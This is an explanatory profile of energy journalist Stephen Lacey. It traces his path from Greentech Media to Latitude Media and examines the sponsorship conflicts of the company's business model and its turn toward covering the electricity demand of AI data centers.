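# Stephen Lacey: from Greentech Media to Latitude Media

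## Who is Stephen Lacey, and what did Lacey do at Greentech Media?

Stephen Lacey is an American journalist and podcast producer who has covered the clean energy business since 2006. He is co-founder and executive editor of Latitude Media, which publishes news and research on the energy industry, runs conferences and makes podcasts. He also co-hosts its weekly discussion show, Open Circuit. Axios (2023) wrote that he was as close to a celebrity as climate technology has. He has spent most of his career covering solar, wind and the companies that build them, but a good part of Open Circuit is now about data centers. Recent episodes include one on states that are pausing data center projects and one on a forecast surge in off-grid data centers.

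Lacey works in trade journalism, which means reporting for people who work in an industry. Advertising, events, research sales and sponsorship usually pay for it, so much of the money comes from companies that the reporters cover. For most of Lacey's career, American load, the utilities' term for the electricity their customers draw, hardly grew. Notes on Winamp, an audio site, for a September 2024 episode of The Energy Gang, a podcast Lacey helped to start, describe a new era of rising demand after two decades of flat consumption. The change matters to anyone who builds power plants, because a new solar farm mostly takes sales from existing plants while demand is flat, but utilities need extra supply once it rises.

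### Renewable Energy World and Climate Progress

Lacey grew up in southern New Hampshire and, by his own account in Energy Impact Center's podcast interview *Stephen Lacey* (2023), studied environmental science and media production. Greentech Media's (2013) press release announcing his hiring lists his degree as a B.A. in journalism from Franklin Pierce University. Both can be right, since he may have studied those subjects while earning a journalism degree. He was already in the habit of asking strangers awkward questions because of an early interest in documentary film.

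After college he became an editor at Renewable Energy World, a publication on the business side of renewables that began in the mid-1990s as a website named Solar Access. The timing was good. Large banks had long thought the sector too risky, but Lacey says investment surged in 2004 and 2005. The publication's website, then named Renewable Energy Access, launched a weekly podcast on March 21, 2006, with Lacey as host. *Inside Renewable Energy Podcasts* (2007), a list on a bioenergy blog, includes episodes on ethanol and the food supply, wood pellets, why wind and solar need storage, and how renewable energy stocks did on Wall Street. People listened mostly on the web or on an iPod. Lacey told the Energy Impact Center that the podcast was more or less the only show on the subject, which made an audience easy to find, and that much of this audience followed him from one employer to the next.

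The show also questioned the industry's claims. Peter Fairley, a journalist who appeared on it, describes two episodes in *Realistic Expectations for Renewable Energy*. One covered a dispute among researchers in organic photovoltaics, an early-stage type of solar cell, over whether some of them had exaggerated their record results. The other, "Keeping the Industry in Check", covered hype across renewables, and a wind energy expert warned in it that uninformed buyers were vulnerable to unreliable products. Pentz (2008), a listener, recommended the podcast because it was easy to follow and still explored the issues in depth.

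Around 2011 Lacey wanted to switch to writing about the science and politics of climate change, and he joined Climate Progress, a blog at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. Its founding editor was Joe Romm, a physicist who had been an acting assistant secretary of energy in 1997, according to Our World's *Joe Romm*. Lacey rose to deputy editor. The environmental news site Grist republished many of his posts, and its index, *Articles by Stephen Lacey*, includes plain business reporting. One piece found that solar employed about 20,000 more Americans than steel production did, with roughly 93,500 direct and indirect jobs. Other posts were openly partisan. His review of 2011 called Fox News's reporting on clean energy "outrageously ignorant", and the headline on another of his posts described a Republican attempt to repeal lightbulb standards as "dimwitted".

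Much of the political debate at that time concerned Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that went bankrupt in September 2011 after receiving a $527 million federal loan guarantee. Before the 2012 election, Lacey wrote that congressional investigators had gathered 300,000 documents and held a dozen hearings and official meetings without finding evidence of political wrongdoing, while outside conservative groups had spent $10.78 million on presidential campaign advertising in six months. In a September 2012 article for the Australian site RenewEconomy, Lacey (2012) treated the affair as a Republican smear of the whole industry. Eleven years later, he told the Energy Impact Center that people who watched the sector closely had known Solyndra was "a house of cards", even if they could not be sure it would fail. The two accounts are compatible, because an honest lending program can still back a weak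 company, but they show how much the outlet influenced which part of the story he put first.

Lacey said he left because writing about the political divide over climate was "such a burnout job" and there was only so much to say about it. He had enjoyed reporting on the science and possible remedies, and he decided to return to what he calls the business of solutions, where he thought very large shifts of investment were under way that few people had noticed.

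### The newsroom at Greentech Media

Greentech Media (GTM) was the natural place for that. Scott Clavenna, a former telecommunications analyst, co-founded it in 2007. He explained in My Climate Journey's *Scott Clavenna, GreenTech Media* (2021) that he had chosen the business model before the subject. He wanted a market with fast innovation, some hype and confusion, and enough venture capital to pay for information, and clean energy fitted. Advertising supported the free daily news, which attracted potential buyers for the company's research subscriptions. Those subscriptions brought in most of the revenue, and the rest of the business was conferences.

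Clavenna said that ordinary trade journalism could be sycophantic and that GTM's reporters were harder on companies whose claims lacked support, partly because they could check those claims with in-house analysts. *Some Final Words From GTM Editor Eric Wesoff* offers some support for the founder's account. The articles that the long-serving editor listed as his proudest included one on a failed energy storage start-up and another on a famous investor's losses on biofuels. Still, the newsroom was covering its own company's clients, since the core research customers were solar manufacturers, makers of inverters (the devices that turn a panel's current into the kind the grid uses) and similar firms.

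Lacey joined GTM as senior editor on February 1, 2013, to cover mainly energy efficiency and revive his old podcast under GTM's "Take Five" name. He later became managing editor, according to Third Coast Festival's undated profile *Stephen Lacey*, and also produced a side podcast, Post Script, which revisited people and stories in the news. He was editor-in-chief by April 20, 2017, when Johnson (2017) published an interview with him under that title. According to the fuller notes at SunCast, Johnson's podcast, he had "recently" reached the post. Wesoff had led the editorial side through the company's sale to the research firm Wood Mackenzie (pv magazine, 2019), which Clavenna places in July 2016, so Lacey was probably promoted between then and April 2017. As editor-in-chief, he hired and edited reporters and hosted two weekly shows.

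At some later point he stepped back to contributing editor. XE Network's *Stephen Lacey*, also undated, lists him in that role and a new one, founder of the production firm Post Script Audio, the forerunner of Latitude Media. He kept making GTM's podcasts there, and they continued after Wood Mackenzie shut the newsroom in March 2021.

### The Energy Gang and The Interchange

The first episode of The Energy Gang ran for just under 50 minutes and is dated June 7, 2013, in Wood Mackenzie's *The Energy Gang* (2013). Greentech Media's launch notice, *The Energy Gang*, announced an energy digest "(nearly) every week" from a regular panel of three. The opening topics were changes of leadership in Washington, the health of Tesla and other electric car companies, and whether attacks on state renewable energy programs were backfiring. Later episodes, as listed by Greentech Media, covered fracking,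 fossil fuel divestment, how well the grid withstands storms, and net metering, which credits households with solar panels for the power they send back to the grid.

The format was cheap to make. The hosts read up beforehand and then talked through the news in one sitting, so the show depended on who they were. Jigar Shah was the entrepreneur. The University of Illinois' *Shah still a thought leader on the business of renewable energies* (2020) recounts that he founded the solar company SunEdison in 2003, sold it in 2009 for $200 million, ran a climate nonprofit, and in 2014 co-founded Generate Capital, which finances and owns energy and other infrastructure. Katherine Hamilton knew how policy shapes markets from a career that included utilities, private equity and lobbying. Lacey, the journalist, chose the stories and steered the argument. The three also performed live at big conferences,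 where Hamilton had the other two strike power poses backstage to calm their nerves.

In *Three influential voices reunite for Open Circuit*, Latitude Media's announcement of the trio's later show, Lacey wrote that their earlier podcast had tens of thousands of listeners and that its audience grew rapidly after Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016. That audience is small compared with a popular general news podcast's but large for a trade podcast, particularly if the listeners finance projects or write rules.

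The Interchange, which began in 2015, went into more depth and was at first a paid podcast. GTM's display advertising revenue was falling even as its readership grew, according to *Greentech Media*, a case study by the software supplier Parse.ly. GTM responded that year with GTM Squared, a paid membership with its own articles, research briefings and podcasts. In Greentech Media's *Grow the GTM Squared Community With Us*, a sales note from March 2016, Lacey offered The Interchange as a sample of what subscribers got and named Apple, GE, Con Ed and Wal-Mart among the companies whose staff had joined. His co-host was Shayle Kann, a clean energy researcher who later became a venture investor. In *Energy audio stars Stephen Lacey and Shayle Kann launch podcasts with Canary*, Spector credits Kann with a gift for turning data into narrative. Guests included GTM's own analysts and outsiders such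 as Michael Picker, then president of California's utility regulator.

Sponsorship from AES Energy Storage, a seller of grid batteries, later removed the paywall from new episodes, according to an undated Fluence post, *AES Energy Storage sponsors relaunch of GTM Interchange podcast*. The post also says the latest episodes will discuss the company's storage product and include a few interviews with its president. It doesn't specify whether those interviews ran as labeled advertising or as part of the show, which matters a lot to listeners trying to judge claims about batteries.

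The founding hosts of both shows left in 2021. Shah went to run the Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office, which had handled the Solyndra loan guarantee. Lacey and Hamilton left in the autumn, when Ed Crooks of Wood Mackenzie took over The Energy Gang. By 2022 the five podcasts Lacey had launched over 12 years had passed a combined six million downloads, according to *Stephen Lacey and the Climate Conversation*, an interview by NEI, the nuclear industry's trade body.

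### Neutral about technologies, committed to the transition

Lacey told the Energy Impact Center that his approach to energy technologies dates from high school. He grew up just across the river from Vermont Yankee, a nuclear power plant, and people had begun to argue over whether it should close. His environmental science teacher took the class to the public hearings and told the students that they should oppose the plant, as many people there did by reflex. Lacey went without an opinion, kept asking why, and did not find the fear persuasive. He wants the energy system to change as fast as possible and tries to be "fairly neutral" about the means.

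Lacey's neutrality still leaves room for judgments about individual technologies. In the same interview, he said there was almost no technology he would rule out. But he argued that hydrogen makes sense in chemical plants and other industry, and not in transport apart from niches like warehouse forklifts, because turning electricity into a fuel and back again wastes energy. He is not especially optimistic. Asked whether the transition would come suddenly or gradually, he chose "slow and steady", and he called the yearly emissions cuts that climate goals require more or less impossible. He focuses on solutions partly because he finds the overall numbers discouraging.

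He is also somewhat wary of forecasts. In 2010, when federal regulators approved Cape Wind, a wind farm planned off Massachusetts, he told a local public radio station that it was basically a done deal. The developers never built it, and he told Axios that he then stopped making projections of that kind. However, the notes for his 2017 appearance on SunCast record a "bold prediction" that offshore wind would become a major player within a year.

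This stance let Lacey cover nuclear power, carbon removal and batteries without having to defend an earlier position on any of them. It also gave him a reason to report on failures, since an advocate of a fast transition needs to know what does not work. In the NEI interview, he contrasted his stance with "drive-by" climate journalism, in which television crews arrive for a wildfire, find somebody to say something frightening, and leave without giving any context.

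A critic could reply that neutrality between technologies still assumes the energy transition is a worthwhile goal. All three hosts of The Energy Gang wanted it to succeed, and Shah and Hamilton made their living from it. A listener would hear sharp disagreement about which companies or policies deserved support, but much less from anyone who thought the whole transition was too fast or too costly. Reporting on solutions also has its own bias, because solutions usually have sellers who are willing to be guests and sponsors, as the relaunch of The Interchange shows most clearly.

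Clavenna, who became Lacey's business partner, told My Climate Journey in 2021 that he worried the success of climate technology companies could persuade the public that engineers had the problem under control and that nobody needed to think hard about policy. He did not aim this at Lacey, but a reporter who gives up climate politics for business news could feed that impression. The Energy Gang suggests that Lacey gave up less of the politics than his account implies, because Hamilton held a permanent seat as the policy expert and two of the three topics in the first episode were political.

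## How did a podcast studio become Latitude Media, and who pays for it?

Lacey and Clavenna founded Post Script Media, a podcast production company, in 2018, about three years before the research firm Wood Mackenzie closed the newsroom they had both helped run. For a time, Post Script produced The Energy Gang and The Interchange for Wood Mackenzie. This gave Post Script work and an audience, but Wood Mackenzie owned the shows, including their names and subscriber lists.

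### Why Wood Mackenzie closed the newsroom

GTM had announced its sale to Verisk Analytics on July 19, 2016. Verisk, a data company, had bought Wood Mackenzie for $2.8 billion the year before. It planned to fold GTM's research arm into Wood Mackenzie, according to pv magazine's *Greentech Media, GTM Research to be acquired by Verisk Analytics* (2016), and GTM assured its readers that its core mission would stay the same. Roush (2021), citing Wesoff, put the price at about $40 million.

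Wood Mackenzie merged GTM's analysts into its own power and renewables team in 2019. This probably mattered more to the newsroom than the sale did, because the research subscriptions now belonged to another department and the reporters no longer had an obvious product to support.

In February 2021 Wood Mackenzie said that GTM would stop publishing new articles in mid-March. It described the move as the last stage of an integration and promised free "thought leadership" on its own website instead. Spector recounts that a spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times more bluntly that journalism was "not core to us". Wesoff asked why anyone would shut a renewable energy news business in the middle of a fast-growing energy transition. A possible reason is that the podcasts, webinars, white papers and events, which the firm kept, can all bring in customers without a staff of reporters.

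### Starting again with Canary Media

That autumn Wood Mackenzie also took over production of the two podcasts, and Lacey and Kann had to rebuild their audience from empty feeds. They did so with Canary Media, a nonprofit newsroom that former GTM staff had set up about six months earlier. Spector, who announced the partnership for Canary, was not a neutral source, because Lacey had hired and edited Spector at GTM. The article still shows what each side wanted. Canary gained two weekly podcasts, and Post Script gained access to working reporters who could add substance to its stories.

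The Carbon Copy, which Lacey hosted, told one news story per episode through interviews with journalists and the people involved, much as The Daily does for The New York Times. It took far more work to make than The Energy Gang. Catalyst, hosted by Kann, kept the long interviews of his earlier show, The Interchange, but moved on from wind, solar and batteries to technologies that are harder to finance, such as clean steel and cement, carbon-free flight and capturing carbon from the air.

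Catalyst has lasted longer commercially than The Carbon Copy, and Latitude still sells sponsorship on it. Lacey wrote in an anniversary letter for Latitude Media (2024) that he had stepped back from making The Carbon Copy that year. He gave no reason in the letter, but the work involved may have been a factor, because Open Circuit, which he launched early the next year, went back to roundtable conversation.

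### Two rounds of funding and a change of audience

On June 21, 2022, Post Script Media (2022) announced $2 million in seed funding, the early outside money that a start-up raises. Prelude Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in climate start-ups, led the round. The founders planned to use the money to reach well beyond the energy business. Lacey called climate an "everything" story, and the company was about to launch Climavores, a show about food, and Hot Buttons, a show about fashion. Clavenna wanted to begin with what people eat, wear and drive.

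The two founders returned to trade publishing on October 16, 2023, when they renamed the company Latitude Media and described it as a business-to-business publisher of news, podcasts, research and events. Axios reported that it had raised $4 million to expand into research and daily news, largely about industry software. The company's announcement named Prelude as its backer and Scale Microgrids, which builds small local power systems, as launch sponsor. Its initial subjects were digital technology including AI, the electricity grid, and emerging technologies such as green hydrogen and long-duration storage.

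Lacey said business media had left a gap. Money was flowing into technologies beyond wind and solar, there would be many winners and losers, and professionals needed help telling them apart. Jenkins and Lacey (2023) argued similarly in *Letter from the Editors* that solar, wind and batteries already had an assured role, but nobody yet knew which business models would work for carbon removal or virtual power plants (networks of home batteries and other small devices that a utility can run together like a power station). Their tiny newsroom consisted of Lacey as executive editor, Lisa Martine Jenkins, formerly of the technology site Protocol, as editor, Maeve Allsup as reporter, and freelance contributors.

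The change also made commercial sense, though the founders did not put it this way. The Carbon Copy and Catalyst together had more than 130,000 downloads a month in October 2023. That audience might be small for a food or clothing brand, but a company selling software to utilities needs to reach only a few thousand people, provided they are the right ones. Latitude Media's sales pitch, *Engage with clean energy and climate tech professionals through podcast advertising*, offers access to such people and reports that 63% of listeners say the podcasts help them discover potential partners, suppliers and competitors.

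### How the businesses feed one another

Clavenna, the chief executive, said at the renaming that he loved the model because reporters, analysts and producers made each other's work more valuable. In his account, research informs the daily news, analysts and editors choose what the conferences discuss, and the research services draw on everything the staff know about the markets. The model closely resembles GTM's but includes far more audio.

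In August 2026, the notes for Open Circuit episodes invited listeners to buy tickets for Latitude's Flex Summit, a conference in Austin that October. The free newsletter, which goes out every weekday, carries podcast episodes alongside the reporting. Companies that want to reach this audience can sponsor the conference or the newsletter, or pay Latitude Media to run a webinar, a sponsored article or a "gated" white paper. Readers usually have to give their contact details to download a gated paper, and those details are valuable to a sales team.

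Research was part of the plan from the start, under the name Latitude Intelligence. A March 2026 study examined the special rates that utilities have written for data centers. A data center's owner can move computing work elsewhere and leave a utility with expensive equipment that nobody needs, so utilities have begun to ask for guarantees. Latitude Media's *What happens when the biggest customer on the grid can walk away?* counts 25 utilities in 19 states with such rates, 18 of them filed in the previous two years. Some require collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100-megawatt site. Energy Central's *Inside the New Utility Rates For Data Centers* pointed out that most of the country, including Texas and California, still has no such rates.

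A Latitude reporter could draw news from the same study, a Latitude conference could devote a panel to it, and a utility or data center developer might pay for details about a particular territory. Latitude began selling that kind of detail on November 10, 2026, when it launched Latitude Intelligence, a subscription business offering "utility-by-utility analysis", according to Latitude Media's *Introducing* (2026).

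If the subscriptions sell, they could also make the company less dependent on sponsors, who pay to be seen in a good light. Research subscribers want accurate information about a market, including bad news about a supplier. Subscriptions protected GTM from sponsors' influence only up to a point, and the same would be true at Latitude, because its most likely subscribers are also companies that its newsroom covers.

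Latitude Studios, the newest addition to the old GTM design, is an in-house marketing agency that makes podcasts, events and campaigns for clients and offers to act as an extension of their marketing teams. It plans and produces campaigns, promotes them through Latitude's own channels and measures the return for the client. Post Script had made shows for other organizations from early on, so in one sense the studio is the original business under a new name. Besides Google, the studio's partners include Columbia University, the utility software company GridX and the transport technology company Via.

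### The investor and the newsroom

Latitude Media describes itself as an "independent" media company in *The energy transition is moving fast. Keep up with it*. It has no corporate parent such as Wood Mackenzie, which could close a newsroom because journalism was a sideline. It is harder to judge whether Latitude is independent of the companies that fund it.

Prelude is the clearest case of a possible conflict of interest. It invests in climate start-ups and also backs a publication that reports on them, so any story about one of its companies, or about a rival, involves its interests. Prelude Ventures' *Latitude Media* says the firm invested because the market benefits from honest storytelling, good intelligence and authoritative voices from inside and outside the field. An investor with a large portfolio does benefit from a well-informed market, but it also benefits from an enthusiastic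 one.

Like Prelude, other venture firms saw a use for media. When GTM closed, Wesoff observed that Andreessen Horowitz and Breakthrough Energy Ventures were starting or expanding their own publications. A separate company with experienced editors can more credibly claim to make its own decisions than a magazine that an investment firm runs itself.

Latitude's record is somewhat reassuring. In his anniversary letter, Lacey listed stories that questioned hyped technology backed by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, examined failures in carbon removal and storage, and reported anxiety among green hydrogen companies. Climate investors have put a good deal of money into all of these. But Lacey chose these stories himself, and a newsroom can be tough on a sector while going easy on particular companies in it. A better test would be how Latitude covers the companies in Prelude's portfolio when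 they get into trouble.

### A podcast for Google about its data centers

*Where the Internet Lives* raises a more specific question, because Latitude now reports on data centers every week. The show, a Google podcast about data centers, mostly Google's own, ran for five seasons between 2020 and 2026. The first season had six episodes. In *A new podcast explores the unseen world of data centers*, Google promised a look behind the security barriers and episodes on the towns that host the buildings and the effort to run them on clean electricity at all hours.

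Google's later seasons followed the same approach. *A new podcast season about people powering the internet* (Wong, 2021) introduced a second season about the staff, whose earlier jobs included professional football and ice cream production. In March 2023, *Hear how data centers change the world around them* (Wong, 2023) announced a third season about the communities around data centers. Its episodes covered a Finnish paper town that became a digital hub and how data centers help solar power. By the fifth season, which ended on March 11, 2026, the podcast was largely about AI, and one episode covered the tension between technological progress and AI's growing demand for energy.

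In 2022, when the show won two Webby Awards, Post Script took credit for producing it. Lacey still named the show among the company's partner podcasts in October 2024. The episode list in Google's *Tune into the world of data centers* doesn't name a producer, so it is uncertain how much of the final season Latitude made.

Google put its name on the podcast, so listeners could tell who owned it. But in their other work, Latitude's reporters have to decide how hard to press Google and other hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run very large data centers, about emissions, electricity bills and local opposition. Having Google as a client gives Latitude a reason to be gentle. It may also have taught Lacey how data centers work well before most energy journalists needed to know.

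Latitude's research on utility rates is some evidence that the company has not gone easy on Google, despite having a reason to. The research is about how utilities can make large data centers carry more of their own risk, and Energy Central judged that the rates' greatest success was protecting other customers. That would be an awkward subject for a company intent on flattering Google, although one report is not enough to judge all of Latitude's coverage.

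### Sponsors, labels and the advertising policy

Ordinary sponsorship is the most visible source of money. The Open Circuit episodes of August 2026 carried messages from an energy conference in New Mexico and from FischTank PR, a public relations firm for climate and energy companies. FischTank is an odd sponsor for a news program, because public relations firms work partly to get their clients into the news. Still, listeners can easily recognize and discount a short message that names its sponsor.

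Latitude's advertising page also offers companies a "drop-in episode", a dedicated interview in which Lacey talks with one of their executives about the industry or their own work. A smaller option is a feature of four to five minutes with Lacey at the end of a regular episode. Many newspapers give this kind of work to a separate commercial staff so that their journalists never interview someone who is paying for the conversation. Latitude sells interviews conducted by its executive editor, and its offer of "a trusted voice in the industry" relies on trust that his reporting helped to earn.

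One such interview, "AI needs a different kind of power plant", appeared in the feed of Latitude Media's *Open Circuit* on August 19, 2026. Lacey spoke for about 23 minutes with Brad Hartwig, chief executive of Arbor Energy and a former SpaceX engineer. Arbor adapts rocket technology to make small, 3D-printed turbines. It set out to build power plants that would remove more carbon than they emit. Turbines are now scarce and data centers need electricity quickly, so Arbor can offer its own turbines as a solution to the shortage.

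Latitude clearly labeled the episode as partner content. The title includes those words in brackets, where listeners see them before pressing play, and the notes end by stating that Latitude produced the episode in partnership with Arbor. This is clearer than the old AES notice about The Interchange, but the label does not show who chose the questions or whether Arbor could approve the final cut.

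Latitude's written advertising policy bars money from businesses whose main activity is extracting fossil fuels and from the lobby groups that represent them. The company uses its discretion with all other clients, giving priority to those with a demonstrated commitment to sustainability and decarbonization. The policy applies to the newsroom, research, events and the studio. It does not cover labeling or keeping sponsors out of editorial decisions.

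So the policy guards against an oil producer using a climate publication to improve its reputation. It does less to prevent gentle coverage of clean energy companies that pay Latitude, which is the more likely risk. It may even increase that risk, because Latitude prefers sponsors that fit its coverage areas, and its reporters write about those companies.

Two days after the Arbor interview, the same feed carried an unlabeled episode from another Latitude show, The Green Blueprint, in which Lara Pierpoint interviewed the head of the battery company Form Energy. In both episodes, a founder had time to explain a promising machine. But in its notes for the Form episode, Latitude promises a discussion of the "grueling realities" of scaling up a factory and how hard it is to build physical infrastructure, while the main difficulties in its Arbor notes are the ones that Arbor's turbine is supposed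 to solve.

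## How did AI's electricity demand become one of Lacey's main subjects?

Lacey first discussed AI as a tool for the energy industry. When the host of a 2023 Energy Impact Center interview asked which interesting areas they had left out, Lacey named AI and other digital tools. (He still called his company Post Script Media, so the interview predates its name change that October.) He said utilities were already using AI to predict wildfires and manage vegetation, and could test upgrades on a "digital twin", a computer model of their equipment. Developers, he said, could find a site for a renewable energy project in seconds instead of hours or weeks. The host admitted that he had never thought about the subject, and neither of them mentioned the electricity that AI itself uses.

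### AI as a tool

ChatGPT soon made AI a higher priority for Lacey. According to the notes for The Carbon Copy's April 12 episode, *Live* (2023), most people might not have put AI among the top five areas of climate technology six months earlier. Lacey recorded the episode with an audience at Greentown Labs in the Boston area. His guests included Priya Donti, an MIT professor who ran the organization Climate Change AI. They discussed how AI could model the grid, help it absorb renewable power and speed up research, according to Canary Media's *Live*.

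Two months later, on June 15, the company held its first Transition-AI conference in Boston. The program, in Latitude Media's *Transition-AI* (2023), was almost entirely about uses of AI. Energy companies could try ChatGPT in one session. One panel discussed how AI could coordinate home batteries and other small devices, and another discussed how to separate hype from real value. Lacey interviewed Pamela Isom, who had run the Department of Energy's AI office, about AI's promise and pitfalls. The pitfalls listed in the program were the speed of adoption, ethics, equity and control, but not power supply.

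Lacey came closest to that subject in a conversation with Savannah Goodman of Google. Google had used machine learning for years to cut waste in its data centers, and it now wanted to run them on carbon-free electricity around the clock. AI was therefore part of the answer to data centers' energy use. A week later, Lacey released this conversation and a talk by Donti on his podcast, The Carbon Copy, as *How AI is being used in energy, right now* (2023). According to the episode notes, the excitement over AI will end in "some kind of market correction", but the technology will still be transformative.

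Lacey's view had not changed by October 16, when the company became Latitude Media. In their launch letter, Jenkins and Lacey listed AI with carbon removal, green hydrogen and "other digital solutions" as technologies that could help close the gap in cutting emissions. Three days later, the second Transition-AI conference, in New York, had sessions on trading battery power, predicting equipment failures and reading smart meters. The sponsors, Sense and Utilidata, both sell AI for electricity meters, and Sense had a sponsored session to describe its work with the utility National Grid. AI as a tool was an easy subject for a trade publisher because many companies were selling such tools.

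The first sign of a change came within a week, on October 25, when Lacey's colleague Lisa Martine Jenkins presented a story by Erin Wong in the Latitude Media episode *The AI wild card for data centers* (2023). Large technology companies had made their data centers much more efficient over two decades and were buying renewable power very quickly. They were trying to run the data centers on clean electricity around the clock, and AI computing was about to make this harder.

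### The turn in 2024

In January 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would need far more power than forecasters expected and that only a breakthrough in energy could supply it. Latitude's reporters also spoke to people who doubted such warnings. Jonathan Koomey, a data center researcher, told them that month that "people just need to calm the heck down," as Latitude Media (2024) recalled in its review of the year. He argued that nobody yet knew what would happen. In Latitude Media's *Data center experts on AI energy demand*, other specialists called data centers a success story for energy efficiency and expected AI's benefits to the power sector to far outweigh its demand.

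Lacey gave the subject a full episode of The Carbon Copy in early March. His guest was Brian Janous, who had run energy at Microsoft until 2023. When Janous took charge of the company's clean energy strategy in 2011, he counted new demand in tens of megawatts. He later counted it in hundreds. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on Microsoft's data centers. Janous said demand had leapt within about six months, while the infrastructure to supply it would take years to build. He told the data center publication DCD that his real "aha" moment was the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

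Where Altman thought the answer was an energy miracle, Janous wanted utilities to get more out of the grid they already had. One method is dynamic line rating, which uses sensors and weather data to estimate how much current a power line can safely carry at a given moment. Utilities have usually relied on a fixed, cautious limit, so a line often has room to spare on a cool or windy day. Batteries and customers who can cut their use at busy times also free up capacity. The argument is a serious one, because a grid built for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year has spare room in most of the others. It was also Janous's business, as he had co-founded Cloverleaf Infrastructure to help utilities find such capacity and advised LineVision, a dynamic line rating company.

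The next week Lacey returned to AI as a tool. He had recorded both interviews at Distributech, a power industry trade show with 17,000 attendees, where he noticed "AI slapped on everything". Latitude Media's *The achilles heel of AI in the power system* (2024), released on March 14, was a conversation with Titiaan Palazzi of the data company Snowflake, who had also spoken at the Boston conference. Palazzi mainly complained that a power company might need three to nine months to gather its data, then only weeks or a couple of months to build a forecast from it. But the results could be worth the trouble, and he described a solar company that turned its panels on edge when hail was coming and a utility that saved more than $5 million in one month by predicting demand better.

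Near the end of the interview, transcribed in Latitude Media's *Data is the achilles heel for AI in the power system*, Lacey asked what might hold AI back. Palazzi said that over 15 to 20 years, computing had grown more than tenfold in some places while data centers' electricity use had hardly risen, because the buildings and machines kept getting more efficient. That trend now seemed to be ending just as generative AI increased the need for computing. A shortage of data centers with clean power could therefore slow down the tools he had spent most of the interview recommending.

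On May 8, Lacey moderated an online event on whether the grid could handle AI. *Transition-AI*, Latitude Media's announcement of the event, cited an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers' electricity use could double in two years, and warned that many American utilities were responding with plans for new gas plants. Janous returned to argue for freeing up grid capacity. Michelle Solomon of Energy Innovation, a policy research group, had co-written a report on how utilities could meet the new demand without those plants. The third guest, John Belizaire, ran Soluna, which builds data centers that use surplus renewable power for "batch" work. Batch jobs, such as training a model, can wait until a wind farm is producing more than the grid can take. This approach suits only part of AI's demand, because other tasks, such as a chatbot's replies, can't be delayed.

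Lacey's Latitude Media podcast, *The Carbon Copy*, also discussed the subject. The episode notes warn that there is only a "very small window" to clean up the grid completely and that AI might make it harder to do so in time. This is a climate reporter's concern, and the Boston program eleven months earlier did not include it. But all three guests favored ways to avoid new gas plants, and two of them had companies that stood to gain. Someone from a utility planning a gas plant could have explained why it did not trust the alternatives.

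Lacey had not decided how seriously to take the forecasts. In an Open Circuit episode quoted by Latitude Media, he later recalled asking Katherine Hamilton on The Carbon Copy whether the issue was overhyped or underhyped, and said a lot had changed since then.

### Crusoe, a newsletter and a conference

On September 18 Latitude held an online forum about Crusoe, a company that builds data centers for AI. Latitude Media's *An energy-first approach to AI infrastructure* (2024) argues that developers should look for energy first and put the computers near it. Crusoe would use clean power or energy that otherwise goes to waste, while Nvidia, its main chip supplier, would keep making more energy-efficient processors. The announcement calls the result "climate-aligned computing".

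Building data centers near the energy source can spare a developer a long wait for new power lines, and it gives a remote wind or solar farm a customer. Efficient chips are less reassuring, because if computing becomes cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that total electricity use still rises. The announcement names no sponsor, though it reads much like Crusoe's own case for its business.

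By October 2024, Latitude had a newsletter about data centers' demand for power, AI-Energy Nexus. It now comes out every Wednesday, and its reporters have kept asking whether the demand is real. A spring 2026 issue (Latitude Media, 2026) reproduced a chart from the investment bank Jefferies showing that about 43% of the data center commitments reported by utilities lacked firm disclosure of any binding financial or contractual obligation. The special utility rates in Latitude's own research are meant to secure such obligations. The same issue carried an advertisement from Shoals, which supplies power distribution equipment to developers and so benefits if the data centers are built.

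The conference on December 3, 2024, just outside Washington, came halfway through the change. Latitude Media's *Transition-AI 2024* (2024) set out three themes. Two, reliability and customer service, were still about what AI could do for a utility. The third, load growth, took up much of the morning. Lacey interviewed Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy, about how data centers were changing corporate power buying, grid planning and regulation. The program also listed Lacey on an afternoon panel with Belizaire and Chase Lochmiller of Crusoe about data center designs that could ease the load on utilities and still give operators speed and scale.

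Amanda Peterson Corio, who led Google's data center energy work, told the conference that the energy industry had "been waiting for" this demand and that it could drive innovation whatever the government did. She said data centers used about 3% of the country's electricity but supported a digital economy worth 10% of its GDP. Google, a Latitude client, had an obvious interest in this comparison, which credits data centers with the output of a whole sector. She still had a point about innovation, because a rich customer in a hurry can pay for a first geothermal or nuclear project that an ordinary utility would consider too expensive.

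Latitude Media's review of the year largely agreed with Corio and called the expected investment in renewables, storage and new technology perhaps the year's most important lesson. It also reported the evidence against her view. Georgia Power, Duke and Dominion had all added gas to their plans, and a new gas plant is a 40- or 50-year investment. The review called it "a stretch" to think that all these plants would soon serve only as emergency backup.

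### "Months before it became a big story"

In his October 2024 anniversary letter for Latitude Media, Lacey wrote that early reporting, conferences and research on AI had prepared the newsroom to cover the nuances of data center demand "months before it became a big story".

The claim depends on what counts as a big story. Latitude's first known piece on AI's electricity demand, by Wong, appeared on October 25, 2023. Nine days earlier, on the day Latitude launched, Anderson and Sweeney (2023) had reported for S&P Global that the power market expected significant extra demand from AI. They cited S&P Global's analysts, who put existing and planned American data centers at about 30.7 gigawatts once all were running, compared with total demand of about 473 gigawatts in the lower 48 states. The forecasts did not yet assume any radical change because of AI. The New York Times covered the subject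 at about the same time as Latitude, since its article is among the references for *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models* (2023), a podcast episode recorded on November 6.

Latitude was earlier than much of the coverage that followed in the spring, though it wasn't first. Axios (2024) wrote on March 18 that data centers, factories and electric cars were putting utilities under growing pressure. Fortune published Sloan's *AI's massive appetite for energy will make or break climate-change goals* (2024) on May 6. If the big story began that spring, Latitude was about five months ahead. Lacey's own lead was much smaller. His interview with Janous came out less than two weeks before the Axios item and more than a month before April 15, when the blog Awesome Capital reposted another interview with Janous, *What Surging AI Demand Means for Electricity Markets* (2024).

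It is harder to say whether the early work on AI as a tool prepared the newsroom to cover AI's electricity demand. It probably helped with contacts, since Palazzi and Google both appeared at the first conference and again in 2024. But a reporter can know how AI predicts hail without knowing how a utility plans for a very large new customer. The podcast that Lacey's company made for Google may have been better preparation.

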